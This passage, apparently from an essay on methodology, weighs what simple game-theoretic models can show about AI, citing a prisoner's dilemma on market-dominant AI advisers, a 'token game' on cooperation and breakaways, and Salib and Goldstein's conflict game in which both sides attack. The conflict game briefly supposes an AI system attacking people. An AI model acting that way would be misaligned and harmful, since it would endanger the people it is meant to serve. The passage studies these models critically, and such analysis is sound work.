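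Simple models are still useful for testing arguments. For example, Shaki and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma refutes the claim that an adviser with most of the market must serve its clients better than a small rival does. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, however unrealistic it is. Simple models can also show what a conclusion depends on. In the token game, a possible breakaway weakens cooperation in the same way as impatience, which gives researchers a reason to study how likely breakaways are.

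The defence is weaker when a conclusion depends on particular numbers. Salib and Goldstein say that only the relationship between the payoffs in their conflict game matters, not the exact values. That is true of their result that both sides attack, which follows from the order of the payoffs. But changing the payoff of 5,000 to 3,999 keeps the order and makes it impossible for basic protections to secure peace. Whether trade can secure peace depends on how its total value compares with the gain from an attack.

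Simple models can't justify forecasts about real AI systems or show that a particular group of agents is safe to deploy. Even when a model has the right payoffs, a repeated game usually has too many equilibria to predict which one the players will reach. A regulator deciding whether to limit a provider's market share would also need to know what is at stake for the provider's clients, how often they ignore its advice and how easily they can switch to a rival.
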